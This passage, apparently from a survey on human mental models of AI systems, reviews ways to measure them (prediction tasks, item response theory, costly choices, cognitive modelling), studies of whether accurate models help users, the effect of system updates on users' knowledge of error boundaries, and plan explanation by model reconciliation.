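Without an explanation, the last step is u = h(x), where u is the user's prediction of the system's output, y. The user's score is the share of cases in which u equals y, so a user gets credit for correctly predicting the system's output even when that output is wrong.

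People can score well at predicting an AI system's outputs without knowing the system. Suppose a system labels bug reports as urgent or not urgent and is right 90% of the time. A programmer who has never used it is also right 90% of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to the system's. If she gives her own opinion of each report, she will match the system in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of all cases, but in only 10% of the cases where the system is wrong. Researchers can therefore include many of the system's mistakes in the task and report the scores on them separately.

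A user can also score well by predicting whatever the system usually does. Suppose the coding agent opens the password file in three of ten repairs. The programmer, who thinks it can't, predicts "no" every time and scores 70%. A colleague who knows that it can, but not when it will, might predict "yes" every time and score 30%, even though his model of the agent is more accurate. Asking whether the agent could open the file, as well as whether it will, would reveal this difference.

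Bin Rawshan and colleagues limited the influence of prior knowledge by choosing topics that most people know little about. Their participants predicted how an AI system would classify wines by their chemistry, patches of forest by their terrain, or people's incomes. The system's answers had neutral labels, "Type 1" and "Type 2", so that nobody could rely on ideas about good wine. One group never saw explanations and served as a baseline.

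That group predicted 58% of the system's outputs correctly for forests, 61% for wines and 68% for incomes. They may have done better on incomes because most people can already guess that education and age affect pay. Each subject also had its own AI system, so the one for incomes may have been easier to learn.

Explanations can also give the answer away, since e depends on y. On the forest data, people who saw bars showing how strongly each factor pushed the system towards one label or the other correctly predicted 95% of its outputs. Without the bars, people trained with them scored 57%, about the same as the group that had never had them. They had learned to read the bars but apparently almost nothing lasting about the system.

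The paper reports that people trained with explanations generally did better even after the explanations were removed. Its significance tests support this in only one of six comparisons, in which people trained with one kind of explanation for the wine data scored 69%, compared with 61% for the baseline group. Testing people both with and without explanations is therefore essential to measure a mental model, which has to persist when the explanations are no longer shown.

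### Estimating how able people think an AI is

Researchers sometimes want to know how capable a person thinks a system is overall, rather than what they expect it to do in each case. A single estimate of its performance is ambiguous, because someone who expects an AI system to get six of 12 maths questions right may think that the system is bad at maths or that the questions are hard.

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, separates the two by comparing answers across many people and many sets of questions. In its basic form, the probability of a correct answer depends on ability, a, minus difficulty, d:

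p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

p is 50% when ability equals difficulty and rises towards 100% as ability exceeds difficulty by more. Teachers use the formula to estimate how able a student is. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) used it to estimate how able people think an AI is, by replacing actual scores with the scores people expect the AI to get.

In January 2023, researchers gave 203 online workers 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, which was either an AI system or another person. They earned a bonus for estimating their partner's score accurately. Two-thirds of them then saw the true scores. The researchers chose language models that performed about as well on each topic as the people in the comparison, so any difference in the estimates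 reflected beliefs about AI rather than its actual performance.

The figures for the questions about cities illustrate the formula. Participants' typical view of their own ability was 0.54, and their typical view of the difficulty was −0.14. When their partner was in fact strong, they placed a human partner 0.79 above themselves and an AI partner 1.72 above.

| Who is answering | a | a − d | Expected chance of a right answer | Expected score out of 12 |
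|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 0.54 | 0.68 | 66% | 8.0 |
| Another person | 1.33 | 1.47 | 81% | 9.8 |
| An AI system | 2.26 | 2.40 | 92% | 11.0 |

With these rounded values, people expected the other person to beat them by 15 percentage points and the AI system to beat them by 25. Kelly and colleagues report slightly larger gaps of 16 and 27 points.

Participants who never saw the true scores expected an AI system to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did, and another person to get 0.8 more. Those who saw the scores adjusted their expectations quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. Even after 16 sets, they rated strong AI systems about 0.6 questions higher than equally strong people.

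The method also revealed a belief that few participants would have thought to mention, which was that an AI system's abilities rise and fall together across topics much more than a person's do. The true patterns were nearly identical for AI systems and people. After one round with a weak AI system, participants lowered their estimates for all four topics, including video games and maths, where their first estimates had already been too low.

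Participants did notice some of the AI systems' strengths and weaknesses. A version of the formula with a separate ability for each topic predicted their later estimates of the systems slightly better than a version with one general ability. The average probability it gave to the exact score a participant named was about 18%, up from 16% with one general ability. Choosing at random among the 13 possible scores would give 8%.

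The AI systems in this experiment were versions of GPT-3 and an older question-answering model. People who overestimated them in 2023 were wrong, but someone who now expects an AI to beat most people at trivia is right. The experiment's lasting contribution is its method, and the method's main limit is that it describes what people expect but not why. Two participants could have the same estimated *a*, one because she thinks AI systems look everything up and the other because he has seen one win a quiz.

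### Paying for a better answer

People may also predict carelessly if a wrong prediction has no consequences for them. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) gave errors consequences in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, which asked 45 people to decide, sentence by sentence, whether to accept a machine translation of spoken French or pay for a professional one. To choose well, participants had to know when the machine was likely to fail.

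Each of 16 short passages came with a multiple-choice question. A separate language model answered it from the final English text, because the participants might already have known the answer. The researchers had chosen questions that this model answered correctly from a perfect translation. With the machine translation, it answered 11 questions incorrectly and five correctly.

A right answer earned 12 points, less a share for each sentence the participant had paid to replace. A wrong answer lost six points. Take a passage of four sentences in which only the third contains a serious error:

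| Sentences replaced | Answer | Points | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The third | Right | 9 | 0 |
| The first and third | Right | 6 | 3 |
| All four | Right | 0 | 9 |
| None | Wrong | −6 | 15 |

Regret is the difference between the best possible reward and the actual one. It increases with both missed errors and unnecessary replacements, so nobody can do well by always trusting the machine or never trusting it. Over the 16 passages, accepting every sentence would have earned −6 points and replacing every sentence 0. The participants averaged 45, so they had some idea which sentences to replace.

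As the task went on, people's rewards rose and their regret fell. Those with intermediate French improved fastest, perhaps because fluent speakers did well from the start. People with only basic French tended to buy more translations without getting better at choosing them, and their regret rose.

Participants learned most easily from text that was incomplete or unnatural, and from errors caused by noise or similar-sounding words. They found the topic hardest to use, although the machine did worse on sport than on science and they knew that every passage was about one or the other. They may not have recognised which topic a passage was about.

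Han and colleagues also gave some participants extra help, with 15 people in each group:

| Help | Average final score | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 64.6% |
| A transcript of the French | 49.8 | 68.0% |
| Highlighting of likely errors | 38.5 | 70.0% |

Highlighting led to the most right answers but the lowest scores, because people tended to replace whatever it marked. A researcher who measured only right answers would have concluded that these participants understood the machine best. The transcript helped people with intermediate French and seemed to hinder fluent speakers, who may have listened less carefully once they could read. These differences are tentative because splitting the groups by fluency leaves only four to seven people in each.

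Choices also reflect how people weigh risks. Suppose that only one of four sentences looks doubtful, and let p be the chance that it spoils the answer. Accepting it earns 12(1 − p) − 6p = 12 − 18p points on average, and replacing it earns 9. Someone who wants the highest average score should therefore replace it whenever p is above one in six. Replacing it doesn't mean she expects an error, and a cautious person would do so at an even lower risk.

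Participants had to judge both where the translator would fail and which errors would mislead the question-answering model. Some of their improvement may come from getting better at the second judgment, which they could do without learning anything about the translator. Researchers could test this by switching to a different translator halfway through. If participants had learned the original translator's error patterns, their regret should jump after the switch.

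### Reconstructing how people reason

A prediction or a choice shows what someone concluded but not how. The programmer might expect the agent to skip a file because .gitignore lists it, or because the agent skipped a similar file yesterday. In cognitive modelling, researchers try to distinguish such ways of reasoning by writing a program for each and checking which program's answers best match the person's.

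Bin Rawshan and colleagues first studied how people reason in the task by asking 20 undergraduates to think aloud while predicting the system's classifications. In each trial, students made a prediction, saw an explanation if their condition included one, predicted again, and then learned the system's answer.

The explanations were either importance bars, which showed how much each factor supported the system's answer without revealing that answer, or attribution bars, which also showed which answer each factor favoured. The researchers found four strategies. The last column gives how common each strategy was in a later, larger study when importance bars were visible, with the range across the three subjects.

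| Strategy | What the person does | Share of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution sum | Decides which answer each factor favours, then weighs them up | 37–39% |
| Sensitive features | Picks a few factors that seem to matter in general and ignores the bars | 22–35% |
| Salient features | Looks at the factors with the longest bars, then recalls similar cases | 18–37% |
| Importance categorisation | Looks for patterns in the bars and ignores the factors' values | 3–7% |

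The last strategy misreads the bars. A factor can matter a lot because its value is high or because it is low, and its bar looks the same either way. One student thought a wine was Type 1 whenever the bar for vinegar taint was longer than the bar for alcohol.

Most of the strategies rely on remembered cases, so the researchers built their cognitive model, also named CoAX, on a theory of how people retrieve them. Each remembered case has a weight, S:

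S = e^(−αd + A), where A = −λ ln(t)

Here d is how different the remembered case is from the new one, α is how much such differences matter to the person, and t is the time since they saw the remembered case. The rate of forgetting, λ, is fixed at 0.5, so a memory four times as old carries half the weight. The model excludes memories that have faded past a threshold. The probability of each answer is its share of the total weight.

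Suppose someone with α = 10 remembers two wines. One was Type 2, differed from the new wine by 0.1 and came up four time units ago, so its weight is e⁻¹ / 2 = 0.184. The other was Type 1, differed by 0.2 and came up one unit ago, so its weight is e⁻² = 0.135. The program gives Type 2 a probability of 0.184 / (0.184 + 0.135), or about 58%, because the closer match slightly outweighs the more recent one.

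In the salient features strategy, only the factors with the longest bars count towards d, while in the sensitive features strategy, the same few factors count every time. In the attribution sum strategy, the program adds up the bars for and against an answer and converts the total into a probability using the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory. If the bars are hidden or don't show a direction, the program works out each factor's direction from remembered cases.

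The larger study had 335 online participants, not counting another 165 who failed questions about how to read the display. Misreadings are therefore probably more common among ordinary users than these results suggest. Each person had two sessions, with ten practice cases followed by 36 test cases, half with the explanation and half without. The researchers fitted every relevant strategy to each person's answers and chose the one that matched best. For 14% of participants, the best match was random guessing.

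To judge the fit, they compared CoAX with three standard machine-learning methods also tuned to imitate each participant. The table converts the error scores into the average probability each method gave to the participant's answer, where chance would be 50%.

| Explanation | Best of the three standard methods | CoAX |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 63% |
| Importance bars | 55% | 68% |
| Attribution bars | 65% | 73% |

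CoAX fits better in every row, but it has more adjustable settings than some of its rivals, and a flexible program can match people's answers without reasoning as they do. The Bayesian information criterion, where lower is better, penalises extra settings. By this measure, CoAX was slightly ahead with no explanation and with importance bars, but a small neural network did better with attribution bars (21.3 against 25.7). The paper's table still marks CoAX as the best fit with attribution bars.

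The researchers also fitted CoAX to the same answers they used to judge it. Fitting it to a person's first session and predicting their second would be a stronger test. Group averages are easier to predict, and average scores for simulated and real participants had a correlation of .99. Despite that correlation, real participants scored 68% on the income data without explanations, while simulated participants scored 61%.

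The evidence supports CoAX as a useful description of the strategies in this task, but a good fit doesn't prove that a given participant used a given strategy. If two strategies lead to the same answers on all 18 cases in a test, fitting can't distinguish them. The program can only select from strategies written into it, which is why the interviews with students had to come first. Bin Rawshan and colleagues recommend using simulated participants to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses on real people.

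### When the methods disagree

| Method | What it can reveal | What can mislead the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Reasons for a belief, and beliefs nobody expected | People may lack the words or invent a reason |
| Sorting, mapping and ratings | Which concepts a person connects | The same link can stand for different beliefs |
| Forward simulation | Whether expectations match the system's behaviour | Knowledge of the task, a common output or a revealing explanation can raise the score |
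| Item response theory | How able people think a system is, and whether they expect it to be good at everything | Different reasons can lead to the same estimate |
| Costly choices | Whether people know when to rely on the system | Caution can look like knowledge |
| Cognitive modelling | Which way of reasoning best fits the answers | The real strategy may not be among the candidates |

These methods measure different things, so they can disagree without any of them having failed, and averaging their results would hide the cause. Suppose the programmer says in an interview that the agent can't read her password file, but pays for a service that stores the passwords elsewhere. She may have doubts she didn't mention, or the service may be so cheap that even a tiny risk justifies paying for it. The researcher can find out which by raising the price. If the programmer stops paying as soon as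 the service costs a few pounds, she probably meant what she said.

The opposite can also happen. She might learn from a newsletter that agents can read ignored files, repeat this correctly in an interview, and still predict that her own agent will skip the password file during a repair. Then she knows the fact but doesn't use it when she imagines the agent at work. Her prediction is better evidence of whether her passwords are at risk, because it is closer to what she will rely on. The interview may show where her old expectation came from, which makes it more useful for deciding what to tell her.

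Before drawing either conclusion, researchers should check that both methods measured the same thing. "Can the agent read this file?" and "Will it read this file today?" can have different answers. A prediction test with few cases may also give a misleading score by chance, and a rating task may have left out the concept that matters.

If the conflict remains, the best next step is to test a case where the possible mental models lead to different predictions. Suppose the programmer predicts that the agent will skip the password file, and the researcher can't tell whether she is relying on .gitignore or on the agent's discretion. He can ask what would happen if she removed the file from .gitignore but left it where it was. If she now expects the agent to read it, she was relying on .gitignore. If she still expects the agent to skip it, she thinks the agent recognises private files. If her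 answer changes each time he asks, she may not have a settled model.

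## How much an accurate picture of the system helps its user

Researchers study mental models because they expect people with accurate ones to do better. Knowing that the agent can open ignored files, for example, would have kept the programmer's passwords private. She also doesn't know how a language model turns her request into code, but learning that might not improve any repair. Experiments since the 1980s suggest that some accurate knowledge helps a great deal and some hardly at all.

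### A control panel from Star Trek

Kieras and Bovair ran the classic test in 1983. Forty people learned ten procedures for making a light flash on a panel of switches, buttons and lights. Half learned by rote, while the other half first studied a diagram that presented the panel as the controls of a weapon on the Starship Enterprise. In the diagram, power flowed from the ship to a booster, which fed two accumulators, and a selector switch set which of the two supplied the weapon.

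People who had studied the diagram learned each procedure in 194 seconds on average, compared with 270 for the rote learners. In three later tests, the last after a week, they used a correct procedure 80% of the time, compared with 67% for the rote learners. Some procedures included steps that participants could see were pointless by glancing at the indicator lights. After a week, the diagram group skipped these steps in 48% of the cases where they could, and the rote group in 16%.

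However, the diagram took 19 minutes to learn and saved less than 13 minutes over the ten procedures. Afterwards it saved about three seconds each time someone operated the panel, so a learner would have needed roughly 120 runs to make up the difference. People who knew the diagram also gave up without pressing the firing button about three times as often as the rote learners, because they wrongly concluded that the weapon couldn't fire.

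In a second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures for themselves. Five of them had the diagram, which shortened the search but did not lead to better procedures in the end. Those five found a working procedure in 7.4 actions on average, when the minimum was seven. Four of the five without the diagram took an average of 26 actions to find a procedure that needed only five, and some of them suspected a trick. But by their third round of practice, they handled faults in about as few actions as the diagram group had in its second.

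Kieras (1984) tested which part of the diagram mattered in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*. Some people learned which switch controlled which path, but they got no story and the components had uninformative names such as "pulser". Others read about the weapon's physics, including antimatter and energy storage, but not about the switches.

| What people learned first | Average actions per situation |
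|---|---|
| The connections and the story | 6.3 |
| The connections only | 6.3 |
| The physics and the story | 17.7 |
| Nothing about the inside | 24.3 |

The last two groups had only five people each, so the physics may have helped a little. The connections clearly helped far more, because people could use them to work out which switch to turn next.

### Teaching people how a recommender works

An AI system is a harder test because it may have no correct procedure to learn. For *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues built an internet radio that chose songs for its listeners. People could steer it by rating songs or by telling it to prefer or avoid music that fitted certain descriptions. All 62 participants had a 15-minute lesson on the controls. About half had another 15 minutes on how the system chose songs, including where it got its descriptions of artists and how it used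 them to judge which artists were similar. This knowledge was practical because a rare word such as "Merseybeat" steers the system better than a common one such as "oldies".

Participants then used the radio at home and came back on the fifth day. They took the same six-question quiz at the start and the end, and the surer they were of an answer, the more points they gained or lost on it. Those who had the extra lesson scored higher both times.

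But they were not significantly more satisfied with the music, and final quiz scores did not predict satisfaction either. Improvement during the study was a better predictor. People whose scores rose more were more likely to think that adjusting the radio had been worth the effort, although improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in their answers. The link between improvement and satisfaction was not quite significant (p = .053).

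Even these weak links could reflect reverse causation, if people learned about the radio by adjusting it. Kulesza and colleagues doubt this, because the number of adjustments correlated with improvement only in the group with the extra lesson (.39, versus .01 in the other group). With about 30 people in each group, a difference that large could easily arise by chance. Some participants also disliked the small music library, which a better understanding of the radio could not fix.

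### The whole truth and nothing but the truth

A human teacher gave those lessons, whereas most systems have to present explanations on a screen. In a follow-up, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguished an explanation's soundness, which is how truthfully each part describes the system, from its completeness, which is how much of the system it covers.

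Seventeen people listened to up to eight songs from a new recommender and said why they thought it had chosen each one. The recommender combined the votes of 100 decision trees, each a branching series of questions about features such as loudness and tempo. The soundest explanations shown to participants included a sample of these trees, while the least sound reduced them to a single question about one feature. The most complete explanations also described the whole process and showed all 15 listeners whose tastes the system had drawn on.

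| Soundness | Completeness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best scores for understanding, and the most trust |
| Medium | Medium | Mostly low scores |
| High | Low | Some of the worst scores, and many unanswered questions |
| Low | High | The second-best average score, but the least trust |

The researchers had expected the middle option to do best because it seemed the easiest to follow. Their results suggest that designers of explanations worry too much about overloading people. Telling people how certain the system was of each choice did not help, and only two people mentioned it.

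Each group had only four or five people, so the pattern is tentative. The scoring also put people who saw simplified explanations at a disadvantage. People lost points for saying that the system followed a single path through one decision tree, which is roughly what the medium explanation had shown them. The penalty was fair because the statement was false, but some low scores may come from people who understood their explanation well.

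Better understanding again did not bring more satisfaction. People with higher scores were, if anything, slightly less satisfied with the recommendations.

### Knowing the parts and knowing the behaviour

Kieras's diagram let people predict what the panel would do. A diagram of a neural network rarely allows this, as Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020) found with WordBot in *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*. WordBot gave one-word hints to help a human partner guess a secret word. It could use a database that linked Paris to France, the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. Someone who knew this might expect excellent hints for "Paris", but WordBot offered "city", "usa" and "plant". The researchers had to analyse its games to learn what it was good at. About 35% of its hints about places were bad, compared with 11% of those about food.

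Eleven people played while thinking aloud, which helped the researchers write a questionnaire for another 89 who played online. The less successful half of the online players believed more strongly than the other half that WordBot adjusted its hints to their wrong guesses and remembered earlier games. WordBot rarely adjusted its hints this way, and it had no memory of earlier games.

This fits the claim that accurate models help people win, but players answered the questionnaire after the games. A player who lost might have decided that the hints followed a clever plan they had missed. The experiment varied how many games people played, not what they believed, so it can't show whether the beliefs or the results came first.

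### Learning where a system fails

The user of an imperfect system most needs to know when to overrule it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. A user who misjudges this boundary will accept some wrong answers and waste time checking some right ones.

They used a game to study how people learn such a boundary. In the game, an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Players could not tell for themselves, because the game assigned the correct answers at random. They earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could also pay for the correct answer, which left them with nothing for that object. Marvin was right 80% of the time in a closely related experiment with the same payments. At that rate,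 a player who always accepts earns an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object, the same as one who never accepts. A player who knows exactly when Marvin fails earns an average of 3.2 cents.

Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One player first learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, then on small blue ones after losing money on them. After another mistake with a small red circle, she seems to have realised that colour made no difference. Most of her errors came in the first 45 rounds.

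Three things affected how well people learned:

- Simplicity: players did better if Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than if he failed on two, such as red squares and small circles.
- Consistency: players did better if Marvin always failed on the same kind of object than if he sometimes got it right.
- The number of visible features: players generally did worse when each object had more features that might matter.

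Consistency probably matters because an occasional right answer looks like evidence against a correct rule. If Marvin is wrong about nine in ten small circles, a player who has just learned to distrust them will soon see Marvin judge one correctly, and may abandon the rule.

The researchers discarded the bottom quarter of players to remove people who weren't trying. This probably also removed some who tried but failed to learn, so the results may make learning look easier than it is. Real systems also rarely fail as neatly as Marvin. In July 2026, *Navigating AI Errors* noted that little research had yet compared different patterns of AI errors.

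### An update that makes the team worse

A user who has learned the error boundary can suddenly lose the benefit of knowing it. Suppose the coding agent gets 80 of every 100 repairs right and fails on the 20 that involve the database. The programmer has noticed this, so she checks database repairs herself and accepts the rest. She gains 4 points for each right repair she accepts, loses 16 for each wrong one she accepts, and gets 0 for each one she checks.

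The agent's maker then releases an update that gets 85 repairs right. The updated agent might still fail only on database repairs, or it might get most of those right and fail on ten login pages instead.

| | Before the update | Failures stay in the database | Failures move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the agent gets right | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| Failures among 20 database repairs | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Failures among 80 other repairs | 0 | 0 | 10 |
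| Her points if she keeps her old rule | 320 | 320 | 120 |
| Her points if she learns the new pattern perfectly | 320 | 340 | 340 |

If an update changes where the system fails and she takes 100 repairs to notice, she loses 200 points. She then gains only 20 points per 100 repairs, so she needs another 1,000 repairs to recover the loss. The maker may well have released another update by then.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with the same game. Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Players earned more than they would have with the old version if the update introduced no new kinds of error. If it did, they earned less, even though the AI was more accurate, because they had to relearn when it was likely to be wrong.

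The paper measures the compatibility of an update by the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

In the programmer's case, C is 1 if the failures stay in the database and 70/80, or 0.875, if they move. Ordinary training does nothing to keep C high. The researchers trained systems to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later versions performed better overall, but C ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Few real updates involve 25 times as much data, so most may be less disruptive than these.

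Their remedy is to change the training so that an error counts for more if the old version got that case right:

L_c = L + λD

L is the usual penalty for errors, D is a penalty for errors on cases the old version got right, and λ sets the weight of D. Raising λ at first improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but the last gains in compatibility required a large loss. Developers could instead tell users what has changed, though Bansal and colleagues point out that updates may come too often for this and that the changes may be impossible to put into words.

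### Tests of shared models in human-AI teams

The experiments so far gave people a better model of the machine. In *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, a Georgia Tech dissertation, Walsh (2023) asks whether the person, the AI system or both should be responsible for understanding the other. She concludes that performance improves when each has a model of the other, but that the effects are mixed when only one does.

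Walsh and Feigh (2023), in *Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams*, report preliminary results from a map-based decision task. Some participants learned everything about the task and how their AI partner worked. Performance was 12.8% lower among those who knew the partner but had an incomplete picture of the task, and 22.2% lower among those who had an incomplete picture of both.

The AI partner aimed either for the best team score or for the best score for itself. When it pursued its own score, people took about eight seconds longer and looked up more information, but the team's performance did not fall significantly. People who understood a partner that ignored them could compensate with extra work. When the AI took people into account but they did not understand it, they put in little effort and did worse than people in teams where the person and the AI each had a model of the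 other, perhaps because they left too much to the AI.

These results support giving people accurate information, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of sharing a mental model. People with an incomplete picture of the task lacked knowledge they needed to do it well, and would probably have done worse alone too. The partner's "model of the user" also amounted to a different goal, but a partner could know exactly what its user wanted and still pursue its own score. To isolate the effect of sharing, researchers would need an experiment like the one with arbitrary map names proposed earlier for human teams, in which neither side's convention is more accurate.

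In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) asked participants to decide whether to land a probe on Mars, with advice from a scripted AI system. To help, they first showed some participants the conditions that the system was supposedly considering, such as dust storms and satellite positions. The system was always right for 90 participants. For another 90, it was right in 60% of cases and failed in particular weather.

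When the advice was wrong, people who had seen the conditions were significantly less likely to follow it. They still followed it about 40% of the time, and seeing the conditions took more mental effort. The paper takes the drop in following wrong advice as evidence that they had a better model of the system. But they may have judged the landing better without noticing that the system failed in certain weather. Asking them to predict when it would fail next would have distinguished between these explanations.

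### Why wrong pictures last

People often don't correct their mental model of a system just by using it. In the radio study, people without the extra lesson understood the system no better after five days, yet their average confidence in their account of it rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7. By then they were about as confident as people who understood it much better. WordBot's players also had no more accurate a picture of it after ten games than after five.

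People may keep a belief about a system even when they see plain evidence against it. Kulesza and colleagues describe earlier work by Tullio and others on a system that predicted whether office workers were free to talk. When the system contradicted users' ideas about how it worked, they often fitted its behaviour into those ideas. In the 2013 recommender study, every participant at some point thought the system used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although all had a full list of what it used. One person read the list several times and still asked whether the system used lyrics.

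Training with explanations can also have little lasting benefit. In the wine, forest and income predictions described earlier, it rarely brought a significant improvement once the explanations were removed.

Marvin's players did learn, probably because they got better feedback. After every choice they found out whether they had been right to trust Marvin, and a mistake cost them money. A radio listener who hears a bad song can't tell whether she gave the wrong instruction, the system misinterpreted it or the library had nothing better. The programmer gets even less feedback, because her repair succeeds whether or not the agent has opened the password file.

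Where feedback is this poor, users need someone to give them the missing facts. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers tell users how well a system does on particular groups of cases. If a note said that the agent often fails on database repairs, the programmer wouldn't have to learn this from repeated failures. Developers can only describe failures they have found, and they would have to revise the note after each update.

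### When a functional model is enough

Kieras and Bovair thought that knowing a device's mechanism helps people only if they need to work out how to use the device and can do so from that knowledge. Almost everyone can make a phone call without knowing how the network connects it, because the steps are few and the phone makes them obvious. Even experts, who usually know both the mechanism and the procedures, may seldom think about the mechanism while they work.

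A functional model is therefore enough for routine work with a system that behaves consistently and gives clear feedback. If the agent fails only on database repairs, the programmer just needs to know to check them. Knowing why they fail doesn't help her until the pattern changes.

A user needs a structural model when she has no rule for her situation. This happens when something breaks, when she wants to use the agent for a new purpose, or when she cannot see the consequences of a mistake. The earlier example of a password in a command's output is such a case, because a rule about ignored files does not cover it.

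The structural model can be very simple, like the connections in Kieras's diagram. It only has to cover which parts of the system can reach which files and where the text goes next. The design of the neural network is closer to the physics of the weapon, because the user could study that design for weeks and still not know which repairs the agent will get wrong. To predict those errors, she needs a record of the agent's successes and failures on work like hers.

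## Explaining a conclusion by correcting the user's model

When users can't learn the facts they need from experience, the system could supply them, but it can't tell users everything, so it has to choose which facts to give. Suppose the coding agent proposes moving the password file out of the project folder before it starts a repair. The programmer thinks this is a waste of time because she believes .gitignore already hides the file from the agent. Telling her "I can open files listed in .gitignore" would change her mind, while a long account of the agent's plan might not.

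In model reconciliation, a formal version of this idea, the system explains a plan by telling the user where their model differs from its own, so that the plan makes sense in the corrected model. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for planners, programs that look for the best sequence of actions to reach a goal. Earlier planners mostly justified their plans in terms of their own model, which the paper calls a "soliloquy". That may be enough for an engineer who knows the planner well, but it doesn't help someone who disagrees because their model is different.

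### A route that looks wrong

A robot is searching a damaged building. Its commander waits outside with a floor plan drawn before the disaster, while the robot has an up-to-date map. Three routes lead to an injured person, and they are compared by travel time in minutes.

| Route | Commander's map | Robot's map |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16, because of rubble |
| B | Blocked | 6 |
| C | 9 | 9 |

The maps also disagree about whether a storeroom is locked, but none of the routes passes it.

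The robot chooses B, but the commander would choose A and thinks B is impossible. Let π\* be the robot's plan, C(π, M) the cost of a plan π in a model M, and C\*(M) the cost of the best plan in M. As before, M^R is the robot's model and M^R_h is the commander's model of the same task. In M^R, π\* is the best plan and costs 6. In M^R_h, π\* has infinite cost, while the best plan costs 4.

An explanation is a set of corrections that changes M^R_h into a new model, M̂, in which the gap between the robot's plan and the best plan is smaller. Every correction has to agree with the robot's model. The explanation is complete if it closes the gap:

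C(π\*, M̂) = C\*(M̂)

| What the robot corrects | A | B | C | Best route for the commander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | Blocked | 9 | A |
| B only | 4 | 6 | 9 | A |
| A only | 16 | Blocked | 9 | C |
| A and B | 16 | 6 | 9 | B |

If the robot corrects only the commander's beliefs about B, she learns that its plan is possible but still thinks A would be two minutes faster. If it corrects only her beliefs about A, she will expect it to take C. She needs both corrections to see why B is the best choice.

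### How much to correct

An explanation that is "complete" in this sense may still leave out many differences between the models. It only has to make the plan look best. Chakraborti and colleagues define four kinds of explanation:

- A model patch gives every difference, including the one about the storeroom. It is always complete but can be very long.
- A plan patch gives only the differences that concern actions in the plan. Here that means correcting B, which leaves A looking better.
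- A minimally complete explanation is the shortest one that makes the plan look best. Here it corrects A and B.
- A minimally monotonic explanation is the shortest one that will still work if the user later learns about any of the remaining differences.

In the route example, the last two explanations are the same, because learning about the storeroom can't change the commander's choice. They differ in the paper's example of Fetch, a real robot that must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may fall over. Tucking the arm also makes it crouch. A user who knows none of this will wonder why the robot tucks its arm, and the shortest complete explanation is that it can't move otherwise. But if she later learns that it must also crouch, the plan will look wrong again, because she doesn't know that tucking makes it crouch. The monotonic explanation avoids this problem by including both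 the need to crouch and the fact that tucking makes the robot do so.

Giving users only the corrections they need can save them a lot of reading. Chakraborti and colleagues simulated users by deleting parts of a planner's model. In four planetary rover problems, the two models differed in ten ways, but one or two corrections were enough to explain the plan. In four delivery problems, the models differed in five ways, and the user needed four or all five corrections.

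Finding the shortest explanation can be slow, because ten differences can be combined in 1,024 ways. In one set of four problems, the search took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences and 48 seconds to almost two hours with ten. A faster approximate method gave explanations of the same length in most tests.

The definition also assumes that the user can plan as well as the machine. The commander can easily compare three routes. If there were thousands, she could have a perfectly corrected map and still not see that B was the best.

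### Doing what the user expects

The robot could also take A, which would need no explanation. Researchers call this explicable planning. The system chooses a plan that is best, or nearly best, in the user's model, which is a form of the "model following" described earlier.

A requires no corrections but takes 16 minutes instead of 6. C is a compromise that takes 9 minutes and requires only the correction about A. The best plan depends on how long the corrections take to explain. If each one takes as much of the commander's time as x minutes of travel, the totals are 6 + 2x for B, 9 + x for C and 16 for A. The robot should take B if x is below 3, C if it is between 3 and 7, and A if it is above 7.

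Conforming isn't always possible, since the rubble might have closed A completely. It also leaves the user's model uncorrected, so the commander will still believe that A takes four minutes when she sends in a rescue team. She may also be puzzled when the robot arrives 12 minutes late.

### The search-and-rescue studies

The first tests with people used maps like these. In a second paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) ran two studies with students.

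In the first study, 22 people played the robot. They saw the true map, a planned route and a teammate's outdated map, and marked changes on the teammate's map to show that the route would work and was the best available. Each person explained 12 plans. Twelve people had no limit on length and mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten had to use as little information as possible and mostly gave minimally complete explanations.

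People explain plans this way when the task encourages it, but they don't spontaneously keep to the minimum. The maps had few differences, and marking all of them may have been easier than working out which ones mattered. Participants were also more confident that the map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written comments, some of which compared the route's cost with that of a particular alternative, a comparison the formal definition leaves to the user.

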